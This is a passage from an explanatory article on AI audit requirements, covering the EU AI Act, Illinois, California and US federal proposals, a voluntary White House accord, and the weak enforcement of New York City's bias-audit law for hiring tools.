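Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them and carry out adversarial testing. The Act leaves some choice about who does this work. The European Commission's power to fine developers for breaches dates from August 2026. The Act's voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, requires independent external evaluators. It allows exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

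Illinois' SB 315, passed in 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's framework requirements. This is an audit in the older sense, because it examines the developer's conduct rather than a model. If Merrow were large enough to be covered and its framework promised little testing, an auditor could truthfully report that Merrow had done everything it promised.

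Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state. In Congress, the Frontier Act, a July 2026 bill, would require annual compliance audits of larger developers and a separate system of independent audits for the very largest, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

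In the White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed on 29 September 2026, OpenAI committed to independent assessments of its safety controls. It says its agreements with the four assessors support that commitment. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that dropped its assessors would face embarrassment but no penalty.

### New York City's experience with compulsory audits

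New York City has enforced an audit requirement for one kind of AI since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the previous year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

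impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so a missing audit doesn't show that an employer broke the law. The employer may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't count, and an outsider can't tell which.

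The city also appears to have missed violations. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to a review published in December 2025. The department relied largely on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline never reached the right office. A rejected candidate also has little reason to complain about a tool if nobody has told her it was used.

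A regulator of frontier AI would at least know whom to ask, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. But New York's law let employers decide whether they needed an audit, and a frontier developer that writes its own framework and hires its own auditor has similar freedom to decide what the audit covers. A regulator would need the staff and access to check some of those decisions itself.
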